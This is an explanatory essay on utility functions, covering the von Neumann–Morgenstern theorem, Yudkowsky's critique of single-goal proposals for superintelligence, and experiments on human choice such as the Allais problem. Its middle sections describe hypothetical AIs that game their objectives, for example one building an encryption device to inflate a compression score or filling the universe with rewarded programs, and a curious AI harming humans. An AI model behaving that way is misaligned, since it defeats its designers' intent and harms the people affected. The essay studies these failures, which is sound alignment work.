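# Fake utility functions: why a utility function can mislead as a model of human values, and when it is a useful tool

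## What is a utility function, and what does it mean to have one?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that are liked more. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, decision theorists use them to study choice under risk, and computer scientists write them into programs that must choose among many actions. In ordinary talk, some people also say "my utility function" to mean everything they care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, coined the phrase "fake utility function" in 2007 for a simple formula that someone offers as the whole of human value. Later writers extended the phrase to any claim to know one's own utility function.

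How far such claims go wrong depends on what the mathematics behind the term supports, which is less than the everyday use suggests.

### From a ranking to numbers

The mathematics starts from a preference relation, written x ≽ y, which means that a person likes option x at least as much as option y. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the person strictly prefers x (x ≻ y). If both hold, the person is indifferent between x and y (x ~ y).

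A function u represents this ranking when u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite list of options, an easy way to build one is to score each option by the number of options on the list, including itself, that the person likes no better than it. If someone prefers a beach holiday to a mountain holiday, and a mountain holiday to staying home, the beach scores 3, the mountains 2 and home 1.

The recipe works only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that the person ranks every pair of options, and transitive means that if they like x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, they also like x at least as much as z. If someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no numbers could satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Numbers also can't represent someone who is unable to rank A against B, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. With infinitely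 many options, a further condition is needed, because a ranking can be complete and transitive and still have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic ranking, which ranks options by the amount of one good and uses a second good only to break ties.

The scores 3, 2 and 1 represent only the order of the options. The scores 100, 2 and −5 would work just as well, as would any others that keep the same order. Economists call such a function ordinal. It doesn't show how strongly someone prefers the beach to the mountains.

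### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ordinal numbers are not enough to guide a choice when results are uncertain. Suppose the same person can either go to the mountains or flip a coin between the beach and staying home. On the first set of scores, the flip averages 2, the same as the mountains, so she should be indifferent. On the second set, it averages 47.5, and she should flip the coin. Both sets fit her ranking of the three holidays, so the ranking alone cannot settle whether she should flip.

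John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern closed this gap in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, whose second edition (1947) contains the proof. They added lotteries to the set of options. A lottery gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with stated probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and a sure outcome is a lottery with one prize. Prizes can also be lotteries. For example, pL + (1 − p)M gives lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise. The theorem assumes four conditions, called the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms.

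- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The person can rank every pair.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 with M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for every lottery N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking as it was.

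Continuity excludes any outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, would be worth an ordinary gain. This condition can hold even when the terrible outcome is death, since a person who drives to the beach accepts a small chance of dying on the road for the sake of a swim. Independence requires a person to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. If she prefers the beach to the mountains, she must also prefer a coin flip between the beach and home to a coin flip between the mountains and home, because the two flips differ only in what she gets on heads. People break these conditions in experiments, and philosophers dispute whether a rational agent has to obey them. Neither point affects the theorem, which concerns only what follows if the conditions hold.

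What follows is this. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

EU(L) is the expected utility of L, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Another function v represents the same preferences through expected utility exactly when v = au + b for some a > 0 and some b. Squaring positive utilities or taking their logarithms, which would be harmless for an ordinal function, can change which lottery has the higher expected utility.

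The main idea of the proof shows where the numbers come from. Suppose there is a best outcome B and a worst outcome W. By continuity, every outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between B and W, and by independence only one probability of B makes them equally good. Let u(x) be that probability. By independence, the person also doesn't mind if we replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. The only possible results are then B and W, and the total chance of B is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the lottery's expected utility. Between two gambles on B and W, the person prefers the one with the greater chance of B, so they prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

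### What the numbers mean

In the holiday example, we can give the beach a utility of 1 and staying home a utility of 0, because the theorem leaves the scale and the zero point free. We then describe a gamble that ends in either the beach or home, and ask the person what chance of the beach would make her indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to the mountains. If she answers 70%, the mountains get a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

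If she satisfies the axioms, that one answer determines her choices in many other gambles. She chooses the mountains over a 50% chance of the beach, but not over an 80% chance. Offered either a 40% chance of the mountains or a 30% chance of the beach, with home otherwise, she takes the beach gamble, because its expected utility is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 and that of the mountain gamble is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

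Ratios between utilities have no meaning. If we add a fourth option, a weekend in the city, at 0.35, the mountains have twice the utility of the city. But if we multiply every number by 100 and add 50, the same preferences become home 50, city 85, mountains 120 and beach 150, and the mountains are no longer at twice the city. The ratio changes because we chose the zero for convenience, which is also why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

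Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from home to the mountains is twice the step from home to the city (0.7 against 0.35, and 70 against 35). Arbital's *Utility function* treats a gain of +10 over some baseline as wanted twice as much as a gain of +5. In the weekend example, this means the person is indifferent between a guaranteed weekend in the city and a 50% chance of the mountains with home otherwise.

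"Wants twice as much" does not describe how strongly she feels, because the numbers come from choices among gambles, and those choices reflect several things at once. HET Website's *The Early Debates* calls it misleading to infer, as many do, that the expected-utility formula turns utility into a measure of preference. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers a certain $1,000,000 to an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $5 more on average. Utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for nothing, $1,000,000 and $2,000,010 reproduce the choice, since half of 1.2 is only 0.6. The second million might add little to this person's life, or she might hate the thought of walking away with nothing, and the 1.2 would be the same in either case. Similarly, two people who both put the mountains at 0.7 would not necessarily enjoy the trip equally, because each person's scale has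 its own zero and unit.

### Two ways of having a utility function

Saying that an agent has a utility function can mean two different things. It can mean that the agent's preferences or choices satisfy the axioms, in which case a suitable u exists mathematically, whether or not anything in the agent resembles it. It can also mean that the agent holds an explicit function, uses it to calculate expected values, and tries to pick the action with the highest one. Either can be true without the other. An animal with consistent habits might satisfy the axioms over the choices it faces without computing any such function. A chess program stores a formula for scoring positions and searches for high scores, but it has to cut its search short, and the shortcuts can make its choices inconsistent.

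People do not clearly have a utility function in either sense. Whether their choices come close enough to the axioms is an empirical question, and nobody has written down an explicit function that covers everything people want.

The two senses rest on two readings of the model. On the as-if reading, a utility function only summarises an agent's preferences or choices. On the literal reading, it is the agent's real goal or something in the agent that produces those choices. The theorem supports the as-if reading but doesn't establish whether the literal one is true.

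In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue this point for the wider family of representation theorems, which are proofs that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described by a function of a certain form. Some of these theorems, such as Leonard Savage's of 1954, derive both the agent's probabilities and the agent's utilities from preferences. Meacham and Weisberg observe that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic is possible but does not make the machine a human teller.

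In their second example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, stay the same, so he now wants Irene Adler in danger but goes on acting to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg accept that such a Holmes may be impossible, because desires and preferences may not be able to differ so completely, but they answer that this is an extra assumption about psychology and needs its own defence. They doubt that it will get one, since beliefs and desires are tied to fear, anger and much else besides preference. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush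 one off the desk.

The statistician Andrew Gelman reached a similar position on practical grounds. In an October 2007 blog post, he denied that a person's utility function for money is "out there" to be found. He argued that actual preferences may be too inconsistent for any function to fit, and that they often do not exist until someone asks about them. Economists among his readers replied that they meant only that a function can encode preferences with the right structure, and that they do without one when preferences lack that structure. Another reader added that a person's utility function can exist without the person being aware of it. These replies defend the as-if reading well, but they do not answer Gelman's objection, because a function that only summarises a person's choices is not a further fact about the person that could explain them.

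R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) that it is a fallacy to say a person prefers A to B because A has the higher utility. The preference comes first, and A gets the higher number because the person prefers it. On this account, "She chose the beach because it had more utility for her" restates her choice without explaining it.

The fallacy is easy to commit partly because economists once held the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely agreed that people make decisions in pursuit of pleasure. Utility meant the quantity of pleasure, and a person preferred X to Y because X yielded more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. He and Irving Fisher helped replace pleasure with preference as the basic notion, but economists kept the word "utility".

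People who think they are only applying the theorem can also slip into the literal reading. *Against utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the biggest unstated premise is that people are "actually trying to maximize something". The axioms don't contain this premise, since they concern only the pattern of preferences. People add it when they infer that someone whose choices fit a function is trying to maximise that function. The post's other objections, such as that nobody knows probabilities to arbitrary precision or can compute utilities in time to act on them, count against the claim that people explicitly maximise utility, but not against the claim that they choose as if they did.

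### Three uses of the model

People use utility functions for three purposes, and a function can succeed at one and fail at another. Fishburn already distinguished prediction from prescription in his 1960s survey, *Utility Theory*.

In the first use, a utility function describes how people choose, so it belongs to psychology or economics and is judged by how well it matches observed behaviour. In the second, it sets a standard for how people ought to choose. A mismatch with behaviour then counts for little, because the person may be making a mistake, and the main question is whether the axioms are right. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky use transitivity to illustrate the contrast. Theorists adopt it as an axiom because it looks self-evident. Researchers who study actual choices reply that most people occasionally violate it, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

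Economists use a model of rational choice that also serves as a model of actual choice, to the extent that people are largely rational. Most sciences don't have this dual use. *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter, points out that chemists don't give advice to benzene molecules. When a model has both uses, it is easy to mistake support for one as support for the other, for example by treating the fact that the axioms look reasonable as evidence that people follow them.

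The third use is to specify what a machine should pursue. *Prospect Theory*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes this use from the other two. It acknowledges that prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge gains and losses relative to their current situation, predicts human decisions better than utility theory does. It still bases an artificial agent's decisions on utility theory, because the theory that best describes people need not be the best one for designing a machine.

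This third use reverses the order that Luce and Raiffa insisted on. A designer writes the function first, the program computes with it, and the program picks A over B because A scored higher. The literal reading, which is doubtful for people, is correct for this type of program. But the designer still needs a source for the numbers. The same textbook raises the question of whose values a medical diagnosis program should follow when a company sells it to a doctor: those of society, the company, the doctor or the patient. One patient may accept some pain to stay alert, or a good deal of discomfort to live a little longer, while another with the same symptoms may refuse both. The designer could put the holiday question to each patient, asking what chance of a full recovery they would trade for a guaranteed partial one. The answers would give the program a usable scale only if the patient's preferences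 were consistent enough.

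## What is a fake utility function?

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky criticized the idea that a designer could write a machine's utility function as a single goal. He had been writing about how to program a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, so that things would turn out well for people. He kept meeting people who were sure it needed only one simple goal, from which everything else would follow. In a companion post, *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he named happiness as one he heard often and genetic fitness as another.

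He called such goals fake because he thought the people who propose them don't really hold them. They value many things and defend the formula by pointing to those things.

### The argument against a single goal

Mathematically, a utility function does not have to be simple. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem puts no limit on how many features of an outcome can affect its utility, and Yudkowsky points out that a utility function can contain any number of terms. He thought his use of the word "supergoal" had caused some of the confusion. He meant the goal that other goals serve, but some people took it to mean the greatest goal of all.

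His main premise is that humans have many values, which did not come from one another. A mother doesn't love her daughter because she has worked out that love serves some further end. These values came from natural selection, which favoured whatever left more descendants. It gave people hunger, curiosity, affection for their children and other drives that tended to have that effect, rather than the aim of leaving descendants. The LessWrong page *complexity of value*, summarising an earlier Yudkowsky post, concludes that we have no reason to expect values with this origin to be simple. Arbital's *Complexity of value* reproduces William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

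Yudkowsky then argues that leaving out one value could be disastrous even if the machine had all the others. His example is control over one's own life. A superintelligence that lacked only this value might keep people safe and comfortable but never let them decide anything, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes a future that has every value except novelty, in which people might replay one optimal experience forever.

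He concludes that nobody should expect to compress human values into a simple formula. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost always require a program about as long as the list of results. If each human value is a separate fact about people, the shortest full description of their values is long, and a one-line goal leaves most of them out.

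Arbital supports this conclusion with a counting argument, which implies that any proposed short formula for human value will almost certainly fail. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so those programs can produce fewer than one string in 10²⁴. But this calculation applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not random. The first thousand bytes of pi look as irregular as coin flips, yet a short program can print them. The counting argument is therefore a reason to distrust a formula that nothing else supports. The case against compressing human values in particular depends on the claim that evolution produced many separate drives.

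Arbital also separates two claims that the 2007 post doesn't distinguish. One is that values might be hard to compress. The other, which Arbital calls fragility, is that a slightly wrong description of them might give a terrible result. For example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it if the missing 50 bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to experience the good life. A future without consciousness or freedom would plausibly be ruined, but one that lacked only a good reputation, the last item on Frankena's list, might still be fine. A long list of values therefore doesn't show that every item is essential.

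### Complexity as the supreme goal

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who proposes that a superintelligence should maximise complexity. He asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children, which the goal doesn't mention. The proposer answers that the relationship between parent and child is complicated, so the machine would encourage mothers to love their children.

This answer comes from stopping the search too early. A machine looking for the most complex arrangement of the world would compare families with the alternatives, not settle on them because they are complex. Arbital applies the same reasoning to freedom and happiness. A little more freedom can make a person a little happier, so a weak machine with the goal of happiness might provide it, but a powerful one would have options that produce more happiness, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness,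 with no freedom at all.

The answer also gets the justification backwards. Someone who valued complexity above everything would have to say that a mother's love matters only because it adds complexity, and that we should stop valuing it if it became simpler. The proposer instead recommends complexity because it would make mothers love their daughters, so the proposer values the love itself. Yudkowsky turns this into a test for any single principle. Its defender has to show that the good things it would bring about are good only because they serve the principle, and listing those things is not enough to show this.

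The test is fair, but defending a principle by its good consequences does not always show that the proposer values something else. A physicist cites falling apples as evidence for the law of gravity, although the law explains the apples. A philosopher can likewise cite our conviction that a mother's love is good as evidence for a principle that would explain why it is good. But the philosopher can't ignore the principle's unwelcome results, just as the physicist can't ignore objects that fail to fall as predicted. Anyone who refuses to say that a simpler love would be worth less does not believe that complexity is the only value.

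Yudkowsky met a real case in 2009, when the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live, gave the talk's title as "Compression Progress" and its subject as the algorithmic principle behind curiosity, art, science, music and humour. By Yudkowsky's account in a later talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should try to compress the data from its environment better and better, which would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky says he replied that the AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts a long run of ones and then reveals the key. The data look random and won't compress until the AI sees the key, when they shrink to almost nothing, and the AI can repeat this without doing any science.

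Elon Musk made a similar proposal when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. He wanted a "maximally curious" AI, which he expected to be good for humanity because he thought humanity was more interesting than its absence. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or it might learn all it wanted to know about happy people and turn to something else. If its curiosity depended on a mathematical measure of complexity, it might prefer random noise to humans, since a list of coin flips, for example, has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than an orderly list of the same length.

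Musk was still making the argument in October 2026. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview, he expects a curious AI to treat human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. The test of justification does little to weaken this proposal, because Musk openly recommends curiosity for its effects and doesn't claim that it is all people value. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes him calling it "the best thing I can come up with for AI safety". The objection about stopping too early does apply. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes that objection to an AI that cares about truth above all else, arguing that happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way of producing truths.

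### Could one value be enough after all?

Some people pass the test of justification. A hedonist thinks happiness is the only thing good for its own sake. A consistent hedonist will say that a mother's love matters only because of the happiness it brings, and that a drug that brought more happiness would be better. Yudkowsky therefore can't accuse this person of secretly valuing the love for its own sake.

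In comments under *Fake Utility Functions*, the philosopher Toby Ord defended hedonism as a view worth taking seriously, though he was not certain of it. He distinguished between what a person aims at and what is good for that person. Someone with a brain malfunction might sincerely aim to have less happiness, less knowledge and fewer friends, and would be worse off if they succeeded. Ord held that the variety of things people aim at does not refute hedonism, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for a person.

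Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and that he regarded this as a deeply important moral decision. He asked why he should listen to someone who told him that only happiness was good for him. Ord considered this an intuition rather than an argument, and said that he had the opposite intuition. When Yudkowsky asked what would count as an argument, Ord suggested a direct conflict between hedonism and something that many people firmly believe, provided that the conflict survived considerable reflection. The illusory discovery seems to be a candidate, but they disagreed about whether the intuition behind it would survive and did not settle the matter.

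The hedonist's position is weaker as advice to a designer. Ord himself had strong reservations about giving an AI the goal of happiness, because he was uncertain and a mistake could do so much harm. Even a designer who was certain would have to specify what happiness is. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that is asked for happiness and fills the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. If those programs are not happy, the designer has to give the AI a rule that excludes them, because the word "happiness" does not provide one.

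Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had confused what people strive for with what is morally desirable. In their view, people who believe in one moral principle don't claim that everyone lives by it, only that those who don't are mistaken. The commenter compared this to physics, where scientists pick a simple law and attribute the scatter in their measurements to error.

This objection exposes a real gap, because Yudkowsky presents the complexity of human morality as a descriptive fact, and a description of our drives cannot establish which ones deserve weight. Evolution also gave people jealousy and hostility to strangers, and few of us would want a superintelligence to promote those just because they are part of human nature. Arbital accepts that nobody can prove the complexity of value without first settling on a clear enough account of what makes values right.

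But the gap does not get us to a single value. People who reject jealousy usually do so because they value fairness or kindness, so they are using some values on the list to reject others. That shortens the list, but reducing it to one item would require a reason to discard friendship, knowledge, freedom and the rest. The comparison with physics doesn't provide one. A physicist can treat scatter as error because the simple law fits the measurements closely and the instruments are known to be imprecise. By contrast, the principle that friends matter only as a source of pleasure conflicts with judgments that many people hold firmly, and its defenders need an independent reason to think those judgments are errors.

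### From simple functions to utility functions in general

Yudkowsky added a note to the post saying that it was only about why simple functions fail to compress human values. When a commenter asked whether his argument ruled out every possible program, he replied that, as far as anyone knew, a complex utility function would work. He said there might be other reasons not to use a standard utility function, but did not explain them.

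Later writers on LessWrong objected to using any utility function, simple or complex, to describe a person. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), Kaj Sotala accepted that an "insanely complex" function could in principle model someone's preferences. But there are infinitely many ways to model them, and he thought we should choose the one that is most useful and whose assumptions are least likely to mislead us. He considered utility functions a good model for designing an AI, since we want an AI to be predictable and have stable preferences, qualities that people often lack.

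Sotala quoted van Gelder, who complained in 1995 that theories built on utility don't explain why an outcome has the utility it has, or how that utility changes over time. They also leave out deliberation, with its hesitation and distress. A function with a thousand terms could still have these faults. As an alternative, Sotala described decision field theory, which models how a preference builds up while a person deliberates. A commenter pointed out that economists predict a good deal by assuming that people roughly maximise a simple utility function. Sotala agreed that he should have mentioned this, but still thought that people should treat such a function as a simplified model for certain situations.

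Qiaochu Yuan went further in *Against utility functions* (2014), proposing that people stop talking about utility functions altogether when they discuss human ethics. He used Yudkowsky's phrase for the mistake that worried him most, which is thinking you know what your utility function is. He described a soft failure, in which people make bizarre claims about what this function implies they or everyone should do, and a hard failure, in which they act on those claims. For example, a father might decide that his utility function is the total happiness of all people, counted equally. He commits the soft failure if he says that parents should not care more about their own children than about strangers, and the hard failure if he stops looking after his daughter.

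Yuan hoped the hard failure was uncommon, and his post gave no cases of it. A reader who asked for examples of people misusing utility functions got a link to a single comment. Another reader noted that this comment was about utilitarianism and didn't mention utility functions. The post shows how the failure could happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

Yuan didn't want people to make themselves consistent around a guess, because having several conflicting values gives them some protection against a mistake about any one of them. If the father's theory implies that he should neglect his daughter, his love for her may stop him. If he suppresses that love because it conflicts with the theory, he becomes more consistent but loses that protection.

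One commenter replied that people can't simply drop the concept. Without utility functions, we can't talk about maximising expected utility, which is the standard decision theorists use to define an ideally rational choice. The commenter shared Yuan's worry but concluded instead that people should not act as if they had a utility function until they know how to find one that isn't wrong, because having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational.

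Others doubted that the standard was the right one, or that we need a full utility function to criticise a choice. Someone with only a partial ranking of outcomes can rank some actions, and can recognise a decision as irrational when a better one was available. The commenter still has a point, because nobody can state or dispute the expected-utility standard without the concept of a utility function. The reply is also compatible with Yuan's main warning, because a person can use utility functions to state what an ideal agent would do without claiming to know their own.

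Sotala and Yuan both accepted that machines might have utility functions. Eckersley argued against this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He started from a premise close to Yudkowsky's, that some objectives are independent and cannot be reduced to each other. Yudkowsky inferred that a utility function would need many terms, while Eckersley argued that the difficulty is combining such objectives into one function at all. He traced several impossibility theorems in ethics to this difficulty.

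## Do people choose as if they had a utility function?

Sotala and Yuan doubted that a utility function describes a person well, but they argued mainly from reflection. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people choose as if they had one. A single choice between two gambles is weak evidence, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows any degree of risk aversion, including none, and some utility function will usually fit. Researchers therefore test whether people make pairs or series of choices that no single utility function can fit.

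### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known pair of choices in 1953. He asked readers to choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Chance of 500 million francs | Chance of 100 million francs | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have had a fortune. They then choose D because 10% and 11% seem about the same, and 500 million is far more than 100 million.

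No utility function fits these two choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, which the theorem permits. Then choosing A over B means

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500),

and choosing D over C means

0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100).

The conflict comes from the independence axiom. A and B both contain an 89% chance of 100 million. If we replace that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing, A becomes C and B becomes D. Under the axiom, this swap should not change which option a person prefers. But it matters to someone who chooses A and D, because the shared part makes the 100 million certain in A. Expected utility does not describe her choices, whether or not they are irrational.

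The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a smaller version in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, using imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. A typical Israeli family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Their 72 respondents chose between a certain 2,400 pounds and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain amount. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. Given that choice, 83% took the chance of 2,500. Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61% of respondents made both popular choices. One of these figures must be slightly off, since groups of 82% and 83% must overlap by at least 65%, but either way most respondents broke the axiom.

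John Conlisk gave 236 students the original problem in 1989, with imaginary prizes of $1 million and $5 million. About 51% chose the certain million (A) over B, more than 85% chose D over C, and 44% chose both A and D.

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí, Berge and colleagues (2020) report the largest direct replication of Kahneman and Tversky's paper. They put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, again with imaginary money, and adjusted the amounts to local incomes. The Allais reversal appeared in every country, but across all the questions, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

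### How fragile is the pattern?

The Allais pattern depends on how experimenters set up the problem. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. The table below shows some of their data. The "reverse pattern" means choosing B and then C, which also violates independence.

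| Version of the problem | People | Fits expected utility | Allais pattern (A and D) | Reverse pattern (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Students, imaginary millions, gambles described in three steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch public, real prizes of up to €25 | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
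| Dutch students, real prizes of up to €25 | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Students, small real prizes, equal chances of gaining and losing | 70 | 51.4% | 4.3% | 44.3% |

Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would fit expected utility half the time, since two of the four possible pairs of answers are consistent with it. The students who faced imaginary millions fit it no more often than that. But their violations were mostly of the same kind, while coin tosses would produce both kinds equally often.

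In the Netherlands, members of the public violated the theory about half as often with prizes of a few euros as with imaginary millions, whether or not the small prizes were real. The Allais pattern also nearly disappeared among students when experimenters described the gambles as a sequence of steps instead of one list of probabilities. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that such formats make the problem easier and so reduce noise in people's answers.

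The last row of the table comes from experiments that changed the probabilities. In Allais's version, B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and only 1 to nothing. Other experimenters split the shifted probability evenly. For example, B might offer a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of nothing. With such gambles, many people take the risk in the first question and avoid it in the second.

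So the fragility of the Allais pattern only partly supports expected utility. The theory does well when prizes are small and choices are simply described, but an even split of the probabilities can produce violations in the opposite direction. People also usually have larger prizes in mind when they speak of their utility function. Blavatskyy and colleagues point out that if high payoffs encourage the Allais pattern, people are more likely to show it in the rare real decisions that involve large stakes.

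Allais's paper also contained an example of what economists call the common-ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between a certain 3,000 pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain amount. They then divided both probabilities by four. Given a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. This switch also violates the theory, because dividing both sides of u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) by four can't reverse the inequality. In the 19-country replication, people split almost evenly on the second question, but the shift toward the larger prize remained. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) examined 14,909 observations of the effect and again found that it depends systematically on the design of the experiment.

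### When the way of asking changes the ranking

The Allais problem threatens independence but leaves open whether people have a stable ranking of gambles. Preference reversals threaten the ranking as well.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered them in 1971, using pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet in each pair was fairly safe and the other was a long shot. A typical pair, from a later experiment by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, looked like this:

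- The safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and loses $1 otherwise.
- The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and loses $1.50 otherwise.

The bets are worth $3.86 and $3.85 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students which bet they would rather play and, separately, the lowest price they would sell each bet for if they owned it. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

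Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but the lowest price she would accept is $3.75 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. If her prices reflect her preferences, she likes the safe bet as much as $3.75 and the long shot as much as $5. Since she prefers $5 to $3.75, transitivity implies that she prefers the long shot, yet she chose the safe bet.

Grether and Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result as it applied to economics. They listed possible explanations, including that people had no reason to think carefully when the money was imaginary, and designed experiments to rule them out. The reversals still occurred, and were no less common when people played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

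A reversal can happen even if a person's preferences don't go in a circle. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the possible causes by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They classified only about a tenth of the reversals as intransitive choices. In most of the others, people overpriced the long shot, naming a price higher than a sum they would choose over it. People seem to focus on the $16 when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose a bet.

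This makes utility harder to measure. In the holiday example, the utility of 0.7 for the mountains came from asking what chance of the beach would be just as good. Like the price question, that question asks a person to adjust a number until two options match. If she would rank the options differently when asked to choose, the 0.7 partly reflects how the question was asked. An economist can still build a utility function from her choices alone, or from her prices alone, but has to explain why one shows her preferences and the other doesn't.

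### Do people's preferences go in circles?

Tversky had looked for circular preferences directly in 1969. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, so people could hardly see the difference between neighbouring gambles. He expected them to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. Someone who did this would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

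Tversky tried the gambles on 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most inclined to show the pattern. He then showed them each pair 20 times, mixed in with other choices. People often answer differently when they see the same pair again, so he counted a student as preferring one gamble if they chose it more than half the time. By this measure, most of the eight had circular preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to inferring a person's preferences from the choices she makes most often. Suppose someone has three moods, each a third of the time. In the first she ranks A above B above C, in the second B above C above A, and in the third C above A above B. She will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a circle even though her preferences are never circular.

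They replaced the majority rule with a test that allows for changing preferences. Any ranking of A, B and C without ties can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". If a person always has some transitive ranking, the three choice probabilities must therefore satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The person with three moods scores exactly 2, and someone whose preferences were always circular would score 3. Regenwetter and colleagues applied conditions like this to earlier data and to a new experiment with 18 people, and found that nearly all the data were compatible with transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment.

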